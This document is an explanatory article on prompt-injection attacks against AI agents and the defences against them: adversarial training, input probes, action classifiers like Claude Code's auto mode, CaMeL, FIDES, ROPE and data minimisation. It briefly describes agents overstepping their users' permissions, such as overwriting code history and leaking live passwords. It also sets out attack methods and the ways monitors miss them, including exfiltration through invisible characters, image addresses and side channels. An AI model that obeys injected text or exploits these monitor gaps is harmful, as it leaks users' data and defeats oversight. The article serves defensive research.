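To improve the defenders, OpenAI used earlier versions of the attacker in training each model since GPT-5.3, and the finished GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6. One early version produced direct injections that pass off the attacker's text as the model's own reasoning, exploiting the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. In environments held out from training, 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded.

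The 84% and 0.05% figures are not directly comparable. The 84% is a share of scenarios, for indirect injections against GPT-5.1, while the 0.05% is a share of attempts, for direct injections against a model that had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The mailbox assistant faces indirect injections. For several benchmarks of these, in developer tools and browsing, OpenAI reports only that its latest model scores above 97%.

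Unfamiliar attacks can succeed much more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test its own and OpenAI's coding agents with indirect injections. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran with full access and no reviewer, 19% of attempts succeeded. A competitor paid for the test, but that alone can't explain the gap between 19% and 0.05%. The gap suggests that resistance to a known attacker carries over only partly to others.

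A model can also become harder to attack by doing less, so OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and gave it tasks designed to reveal needless refusals. OpenAI found that normal capabilities were unaffected and concluded that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions without becoming more reluctant to use its tools.

### Why a more successful attacker can be a worse teacher

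Developers tend to judge an attacking model by how often it succeeds. He et al. tested whether training against a more successful attacker makes a model more robust. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 training tasks, then trained each model on the injections that had worked. They used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. They then tried three new attack methods on the trained models in 40 AgentDojo scenarios and recorded the worst result.

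After reinforcement learning, the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks failed in 27.5% of the new scenarios, compared with 47.5% for the model trained on PISmith's, even though PISmith had looked like the better attacker. On the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
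|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

*Share of 40 scenarios in which the most successful of three new attacks reached its goal, by the source of the training attacks. Figures from He and colleagues.*

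PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four settings. But there were only 40 scenarios, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and the Llama differences amount to one or two scenarios. The main evidence against PISmith is the large gap in the first row.

He and colleagues think both attackers had found a few tricks and kept rewording them. For example, an attacker that has learned to claim the user's task is already finished can word that claim in many ways, but a defender trained on all of them learns to ignore only one trick. Existing methods reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording.

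PIPETTE, their own method, measures variety by strategy. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies. A grader then gives each new injection a score E, between 0 and 1, for how fully the dictionary explains it. Besides the ordinary reward for success, the attacker earns S × (1 − E), where S is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A reworded version of a known strategy has an E close to 1, so it earns almost nothing extra.

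This attacker succeeded on more training tasks than the other two, and its attacks produced the most robust defender in every setting. A high success rate in training therefore does no harm, but it can hide a lack of variety in the attacks. He and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the sets of attacks also differed in size and nobody has checked their grader against human judgement.

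They also found that training can make an agent too cautious. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to 15%. A single score for the whole task doesn't distinguish between obeying the injection and giving up, so PIPETTE also scores individual tokens. It rewards tokens that the model would have been more likely to produce if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. It also trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Outside text may supply facts for that goal but can't authorise a new one. This rule is stricter than the ranking formula and would cover the planted email that the formula lets through. After the full training, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

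PIPETTE also helped GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that already had the company's ranking built in. An adaptive search broke the model in 92.5% of scenarios before PIPETTE and 10% after. The search used a small attacking model and about 250 attempts per scenario, so a better-equipped attacker would probably succeed more often.

RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked frozen models, against which one good trick keeps working. GPT-Red's defenders kept learning during training, which should make any one trick less effective over time. This difference may matter, but GPT-Red's 84% shows only how strong the attacker is. Evidence that GPT-5.6 became more robust has to come from tests of GPT-5.6.

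### Probes on incoming content and classifiers on outgoing actions

Because trained models still fail sometimes, both companies add monitoring. One form of monitoring is the prompt injection probe. Anthropic's browser extension, for example, uses probes to scan all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. In November 2025, an adaptive attacker that Anthropic had built succeeded in 8.0% of its attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The extension's original safeguards lowered that rate only slightly, to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%.

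OpenAI doubts that probes can catch the best attacks, which now read like plausible office correspondence, as the EchoLeak email did. Recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Probes also raise false alarms, and even a correct alarm can leave the user worse off, because a probe that discards a suspicious document also discards the information the user wanted. When He and colleagues put a detector called PromptGuard in front of Qwen3-4B, it stopped nearly all attacks that imitated chat markers, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks. Without protection it finished 32%, even though it often obeyed the attacker.

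A classifier can also check whether the user would have wanted an outgoing action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines such a classifier with a probe in auto mode, which became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design.

The probe scans whatever a tool returns, such as a file, a web page or command output, before the agent sees it. If the content looks like an injection, the probe lets it through with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. This keeps the information available, but the agent can still be fooled.

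The system lets the agent read and search files and make edits inside the user's project, which the user can undo. All other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) and works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. It reasons through the case at length and decides again only if that first verdict is to block.

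The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Ordinary code removes the tool outputs, so an injection in a web page never reaches the classifier. It also removes the agent's explanations, so a deceived agent can't persuade the classifier that its actions are justified. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address, and the agent obeys. The classifier can't see the file, but it can see the agent sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned. However, without the tool outputs, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

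Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own staff and 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft, many of them disguised. The quick first stage alone missed 1.8% of the thefts but blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised missed thefts to 5.7%. The full system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped without any attacker. In these misses, the classifier had usually identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, for instance by treating a request to clean up code as permission to overwrite its history.

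When the system blocks an agent, it explains why, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to the user. Anthropic has since added sending code or secrets to outside destinations to the actions that the classifier should never approve, and has given the classifier information about whether a destination is public or private. Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, attacked the system and then tested the repairs, partly with attacks that Anthropic never saw. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

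Anthropic argues that the two layers compound, since an attacker must get past the probe and then make the agent take an action that passes a classifier that isn't shown the injected text. That is plausible, but the two miss rates can't simply be multiplied, because an attack disguised as part of the user's task could weaken both layers at once.

In the test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the latest Claude models ran without auto mode, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the monitoring's effect. OpenAI's equivalent setting, Auto-review, made a clearer difference, cutting the success rate of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

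Anthropic also defends the new default by comparing auto mode with human reviewers, but it acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes a more confident statement from Anthropic's Cat Wu, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that less than three weeks after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks that got past auto mode in three or four runs out of five. Those samples are tiny, but one repeatable attack is enough to show that the result of zero successes in 720 attempts cannot be assumed to hold beyond the 72 scenarios tested.

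### Whether the flaw is inherent

The main objection to this view, raised by David C, is that training can't create a boundary that the architecture lacks. Wen and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent is useful because it follows instructions and reasons about context, and that it becomes more susceptible to injection as those abilities improve. Recent results don't fit this argument well. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.1 and fell for far fewer of the same attacks, although OpenAI had to train it specifically to resist them. David C's objection still holds, because a low failure rate is not a boundary. OpenAI more or less concedes this when it says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees challenging.

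There is a separate dispute about whether a guarantee is impossible or just hasn't been found yet. Schneier (2026) welcomed the model's results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, published on 31 July, but wrote that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". A reader called A Nonny Bunny objected that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks and didn't prove this. The reader granted that current models, which process a single undifferentiated stream of tokens, may always be open to some confusion about which tokens to trust, but thought other architectures might not be.

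Another commenter, Clive Robinson, replied with an argument from the theory of secret communication. Two parties who share some knowledge can always hide a message from a third who lacks it, so no guard that inspects a model's inputs and outputs can catch every injection. This is a good reason not to rely on probes alone, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a model could in principle read an instruction the guard missed and not act on it. Robinson also pointed out that a model's weights stay fixed for months, so an attack that works once keeps working until the developer changes them. OpenAI's cycle of finding attacks and retraining is meant to shorten that period.

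The theorem by Pant and colleagues is the closest thing to a proof. It supports the objecting reader's caution because it would not apply to a model that represented trusted and untrusted text differently throughout.

Researchers have taken some steps in that direction. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Tong Wu and others to learn a separate vector for each role and add it to the vector of every token from that role. ASIDE's rotation of data tokens serves the same purpose. In both designs the application assigns the label, so an attacker can't forge it by imitating role markers or the style of a trusted message. But the model still has to learn how the label should affect its behaviour, and ASIDE's mixed results suggest that it can learn this imperfectly. No one has proved the impossibility claim for architectures in general or built one that refutes it.

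In March 2026, OpenAI advised developers to plan for some attacks succeeding and to design their systems so that a manipulated agent can do only limited harm.

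## The view that the surrounding system must limit what a deceived model can do

The NCSC also expects some attacks to succeed, but its advice is stricter. David C tells developers to judge a system's risk by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. For the mailbox assistant, a stranger with access to the company's mail, its contract files and a way to fetch web pages could steal every contract. The potential harm is therefore serious even if injections rarely succeed.

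David C proposes limiting the system's actions with ordinary code, which applies the same rule whatever an email contains. If the web tool refuses every address outside a list of supplier websites, a deceived model can't fetch a page from the attacker's server, although attackers do find ways around such lists. He writes that a language model may be the wrong choice if the system can't tolerate the residual risk, which is security engineers' term for the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place.

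He also recommends measures that only lower the odds of a successful attack, such as marking outside text as data. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also wants developers to keep detailed logs, since attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attempt early. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, when websites came to depend on databases before most had protected them, and a decade of breaches followed.

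Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, he maintains that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the trifecta's three properties. Outward communication is usually the easiest to give up, and OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts it with fixed rules.

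Willison also doubts that a model can reliably judge which actions are safe. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell a coding agent to run a helper program before the tests. Developers follow instructions like these every day, so he can't see how any version of Anthropic's auto mode would catch a helper that steals data.

### Dropping the model's privileges

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who emails the company has no right to open its contracts, so the mailbox assistant should not be able to open them either once it has read the stranger's email. After reading a message from a colleague in the legal department, it could still open whatever that colleague may open.

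Taking away the assistant's access to the contract files comes too late if it opened a contract before reading the stranger's email, because the prices are already in its context. The system then also has to block every way the prices could reach the stranger. To do that, it needs a record of what the model has read, who could have written it and who may see it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a coarser test that needs no such record. It lists three properties: (A) the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change state or communicate externally. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does. Property C is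 broader than the matching part of Willison's trifecta because it also covers actions such as deleting files or making payments.

If the company keeps the assistant's access to outside mail and contracts but removes web fetching, links and images, the assistant has A and B but not C, so it passes. Meta allows a looser version in its own example, where an email agent may write to trusted recipients, or to anyone else once a person has checked the draft.

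The morning summary could still contain false bank details for a supplier, and the manager might pay the attacker by hand. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, and counts this among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. But a payment to a false bank account could easily cost a purchasing department more than a leaked price list would.

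The rule is also easy to break by accident. Saved notes could carry text from a hostile email into a session where the assistant has web access. Saving a note changes state, so strictly read it counts as C, but a developer who thinks only about outgoing messages could miss it. Meta lets an agent change its configuration partway through a session if this breaks the attack path. For example, an agent could browse the web without private data, then permanently turn off communication before it opens internal systems.

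### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences depend on current language models. They instead describe six ways to build narrower agents that are still useful. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

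| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Very little through outside content, but the agent can handle only requests its developer foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
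| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, for another step to combine | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and the reading model | Corrupt the values that the program passes along |
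| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query, but not the wording of the answer |

*Summarised from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Context-minimisation is aimed at injections in the user's own prompt.*

The patterns differ in strength, and a fixed list of tools can offer less protection than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has committed to using only search and move commands. An injected instruction could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

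They also work through an email and calendar assistant much like the company's. They argue that the assistant would give up little by planning in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email contains. But suppose the user asks it to reply to a message from an attacker. The plan allows a reply, and hidden text in the message could make the assistant look up extra information and encode it in the reply as invisible characters. Even a careful user could miss this when approving the draft. Splitting the work between two models doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model that drafts the reply may hold sensitive data and can still produce text that the attacker controls.

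Isolating the model from outside text makes successful attacks much rarer. In an ordinary agent, an injected instruction stays in the context, and the model rereads it at every step. Wen and colleagues found that on tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded in 61% of cases when they arrived in the first round, 15% in the second and 6% in the third. Their system, AgentSys, gives each tool call to a worker with its own context and returns only values in an agreed format to the main agent. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 2.19% of test cases with isolation alone and 0.78% with extra checks. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without a defence. However, a value can have the right format and still be wrong, as when an attacker's email address is returned in place of the correct one.

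### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

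Debenedetti and colleagues noticed a flaw in this arrangement, which Willison readily accepted. If the user asks the system to send a document to an address in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. Hidden text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model never sees the injection and its plan stays the same, but it sends the document to the attacker because the attacker has changed the data the plan uses.

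CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and attaches tags to every value. These tags, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values inherits their history. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

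In the mailbox example, the manager asks for a summary of the new mail. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a program that fetches the mail, has the quarantined model summarise it and displays the result. The program is the same whether or not the inbox contains the hostile email. The quarantined model may be deceived by the injected instruction to open a contract and fetch a page, but it has no tools to do either, and nothing it returns can add a step to the program. The contract prices are safe because no step reads them.

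A harder case arises if the company adds a tool for sending mail. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send a supplier's account manager the price schedule from their contract, using the address in the supplier's latest email. The plan might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email_about("supplier")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the account manager's address", email)
prices  = open_contract("supplier", part="price schedule")
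send_email(to=address, body=prices)
```

The tag on `address` records that it came from an outside email, and the tag on `prices` records that it came from a contract that the manager, the legal department and the supplier's account manager may read. The company's email policy requires every recipient to be on the list of permitted readers.

If the email is genuine, the quarantined model returns the account manager's address, the interpreter finds it on the list, and the message goes out. If an attacker posing as the supplier sent the email, with hidden text that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the program still runs as written until the last line. There the interpreter finds that the recipient may not read the price schedule, and it either refuses to send the message or asks the manager. A Dual LLM system without the tags would have sent the prices to the attacker.

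The interpreter doesn't have to detect the attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. But because it can't distinguish honest requests from malicious ones, it will also stop a legitimate message if the supplier has just appointed a new account manager whose address isn't on the list.

The design can also keep sensitive data from the outside provider of the planning model. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the company's own computers could do the quarantined work. The provider would then see the manager's requests but not the mail or the contracts.

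### What CaMeL costs and how well it holds up

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo under its strict default, which rejects a tool call if any argument depends on untrusted data. They say many of the failures were safe tasks that CaMeL blocked because it treats all untrusted input as equally risky. This explanation is plausible, although they work for a security company and propose their own additions to CaMeL.

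How much these limits reduce a system's usefulness depends heavily on the kind of work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking environment. Banking tasks often take a payee or an amount from a bill or a message, which is the kind of data flow a strict policy forbids.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent security figures, from a version of AgentDojo extended to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks reached their goal in 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately. CaMeL ran without any data policies, so the improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planning models.

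The remaining 0.2% matters because it shows that a system can leak data even when each agent in it follows the rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the result as untrusted and kept it from its own planner, but then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent treated the request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planner read the injected text and added a step that emailed the data out.

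Their repair gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values, so that tags are not lost in the handover. With this repair, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of test cases. Agents also completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL limits actions, so it does little about false content in answers. The quarantined model can still write a summary with the wrong bank details. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect what the agent tells the user, and that a summary could repeat a hidden instruction to forward a file, which a trusting reader might follow. Displaying the answer can also leak data. The quarantined model reads all the new mail at once, so an injected email could make it leak the other emails through an image address, as in the Superhuman test, unless the company also writes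 a policy for the display step.

Side channels are indirect signals, such as timing or the number of requests, from which an observer can work out a secret. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program reads a secret number and sends a harmless web request that many times. Anyone who can see the server's log can count the requests. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition also reveals one bit of information, which is whether the secret meets that condition.

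Garby and colleagues found two subtler leaks. CaMeL can block an email inside a branch of the program that runs only if, for example, an account balance is high. But a program could set a public marker to "rich" at the start and change it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, that change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the value as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. The second leak occurs because CaMeL tries again after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. An attacker can't directly request such a program, because the planner reads only the user's request. Still, the leaks show that CaMeL's tracking doesn't amount to a proof of security.

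Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for agents and used a proof checker to verify, within stated limits, that its tracking has no such gaps. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

Writing policies may be a bigger obstacle in practice. Each tool needs its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves list writing and maintaining policies as a limitation. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds it hard himself.

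CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole job, such as that an agent must resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the entire program against such rules before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule, the planner receives an example of how and tries to repair the program. Checking first also avoids running a long plan whose last step was always going to fail.

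### Secrecy and integrity labels in FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and uses ordinary code to enforce rules about where the data may go. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s. Microsoft's version for agents, FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the secrecy label lists the people who may read it.

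When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label on each count. It is trusted only if both pieces were trusted, and its permitted readers are those who could read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the manager, the legal department and the supplier may read a contract, and the manager and a stranger may read the stranger's email, then only the manager may read a summary of both. This handles the case that the privilege-drop rule left unclear, where the assistant reads the contract before the email.

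FIDES applies two policies to tool calls. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and every argument that matters, came from trusted data. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Under the second policy, an injection can still influence the agent, but the damage is limited because the data can go only to people who could already see it. A system can require both policies, or accept a message that satisfies either.

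Under these rules, once an ordinary agent read one outside email, its whole context would become untrusted and it could take no further consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in named variables that the planning model can pass to tools without seeing their contents. The planning model can also send a variable to a quarantined model with a question.

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the main difference between FIDES and CaMeL is that a FIDES agent can choose to open a variable and change its plan based on what it finds. Its context then takes on the variable's label, and the agent is barred from some later actions. Costa and colleagues also suggest relaxing the rules for very short answers. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting,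 an attacker controls one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions make it hard to tell an acceptable release of information from a leak.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, the benchmark recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected them by hand and discounted all three, leaving zero. They didn't count attacks that altered only the text of an answer, for example, so the zero is not evidence that the answers were true.

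| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

*Share of users' tasks completed when nobody was attacking. Figures from Costa and colleagues.*

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies in every domain except travel, but far fewer than an agent with no policies. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o often mixed up the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. A better model can't recover the rest, because some tasks conflict with the policies by design. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and do what it says.

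Kolluri and colleagues, who also work mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons exaggerate the loss of usefulness. When a policy blocks an action, the test counts the task as a failure, but a real system could ask the user. Many ordinary agents already ask before every important action, so labels could reduce the number of questions. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but knows the labels and policies, so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email and the agent does them all without asking about each one. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any.

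FIDES's guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from the order in which the agent calls its tools, or from timing. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because preventing every such inference would require forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. The guarantee also assumes that someone has labelled the data correctly.

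### ROPE and rules that depend on the task

CaMeL and FIDES have trouble with legitimate values from outside sources, such as the new account manager's address. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that no single rule can be right for every request. The agent should accept no other address if the manager types one into the request, but it has to accept one from the supplier's email if the manager tells it to look there.

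ROPE therefore sets new rules for each task. Before the work begins, a language model reads the user's request and other trusted information, but no outside content, and specifies where each sensitive argument may come from. The rules can allow three kinds of source: the request itself, an authenticated source that the user named, and the user's own protected records, such as a log of completed orders. As the agent works, ordinary code labels everything it reads by origin. When the agent tries to send a message or make a payment, the code checks that the value of each sensitive argument appears in full in a source the rules allow. ROPE lets the agent choose and reorder its steps, which CaMeL's fixed program doesn't allow.

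In the price schedule example, the manager has named the supplier's email as the source of the address. If the mail system can verify that an email came from the supplier, ROPE accepts the address in it, even a new one. A forged email fails that check, so the attacker's address appears in no accepted source and the message doesn't go out. However, an attacker who has broken into the supplier's own account can send an email that passes every check.

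Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often need information from outside content to finish a task. With the small model GPT-4o-mini and no defence, attacks succeeded in 49.6% of cases and the agent completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks. ROPE cut attack success to 0.3% and task completion to 36.7%. With three other defences that restrict an agent's actions, the agent completed only 18.3%, 15.0% and 6.7% of the tasks. Across four models, ROPE kept attack success between 0.2% and 0.3%, and the agent completed at most 84% as many tasks as it did without a defence. Attacks that the researchers optimised against ROPE while it was running made little difference.

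They also proved that a value found only in text an attacker could have written can never reach a guarded argument, however the attacker phrases the injection. The proof covers only the arguments that developers choose to guard, and ROPE lets all read-only tools run without a check. In the original attack on the mailbox assistant, the prices leaked through the address of a web page that the assistant fetched. Under Ma and colleagues' definitions, any tool that sends data out needs guarding, so the company would have to classify web fetching as sending. If it listed the tool as read-only, which is a natural mistake because fetching a page looks like reading, the attack would work as before.

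## The view that sensitive data should be kept out of the model's reach

CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE all leave the contract files connected to the mailbox assistant and restrict what it can do with them. A company that configures the restrictions wrongly can still leak a contract. Data protection authorities and many security practitioners first ask whether the assistant needs the contracts at all, because an injected instruction cannot make it leak a file it has no way to open.

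Lawyers call this data minimisation, which means giving a system only the data its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. UK and EU law require it for personal data whether or not anyone attacks the system, and it also limits the harm from ordinary mistakes. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The same mistake would have done far less damage on a computer without live passwords.

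### What regulators and OWASP advise

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO was the first data protection regulator to address the subject, though the report is not formal guidance. Its main advice on access, in *Data protection and privacy risks*, is that organisations need a justifiable reason for each kind of information an agent can use, not just the chance that it might be useful one day. The ICO also warns against defining an agent's purpose too broadly. A purpose like "helping staff with their work" would justify almost any access.

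The ICO suggests choosing an agent's tools and databases carefully, masking personal information, and having the agent ask a person before reading it. It compares this to the security principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the rights its job requires.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how strictly to limit an agent's access to data. Many wanted organisations to choose in advance what an agent can reach. Some expected users to open up more data after seeing that the system worked, and others preferred wide access from the start because context helps an agent learn and personalise its answers. Opening access gradually is a sensible way to catch ordinary errors, but it is weak protection against injection, because months of good summaries of honest mail are little evidence of how an assistant will handle a hostile email.

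The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates it to 18 February and describes the AEPD as the first European authority to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The AEPD wants a separate access policy for each job an agent does, and it applies data minimisation to each step within a job. When an agent answers an email, for example, the step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the message needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text. The AEPD also tells organisations to assume that failures will happen, and warns that accumulating safeguards without evidence that they work is "security theatre".

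The Dutch authority more bluntly warned people on 12 February 2026 against using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and similar systems, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*. Users give OpenClaw full access to their computer, including email, files and online services, and the authority saw major risks of data breaches and account takeovers.

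The detailed advice on agents has come from the EU's national data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, has been working on the broader question of how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. In its annual report for 2025, the EDPB (2026) announced that it would issue joint guidelines on this with the European Commission in 2026.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, treats this as a security problem. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers systems that can do damage because they have more functions, permissions or autonomy than their work requires. The example it gives closely resembles the purchasing manager's assistant. A developer wants an assistant to summarise incoming mail and installs an add-on that can also send messages. A hostile email then makes the assistant search the inbox for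 sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP recommends an add-on that can only read mail, and advises against open-ended tools, such as one that fetches any web address. It also recommends that the mail system check every request itself instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

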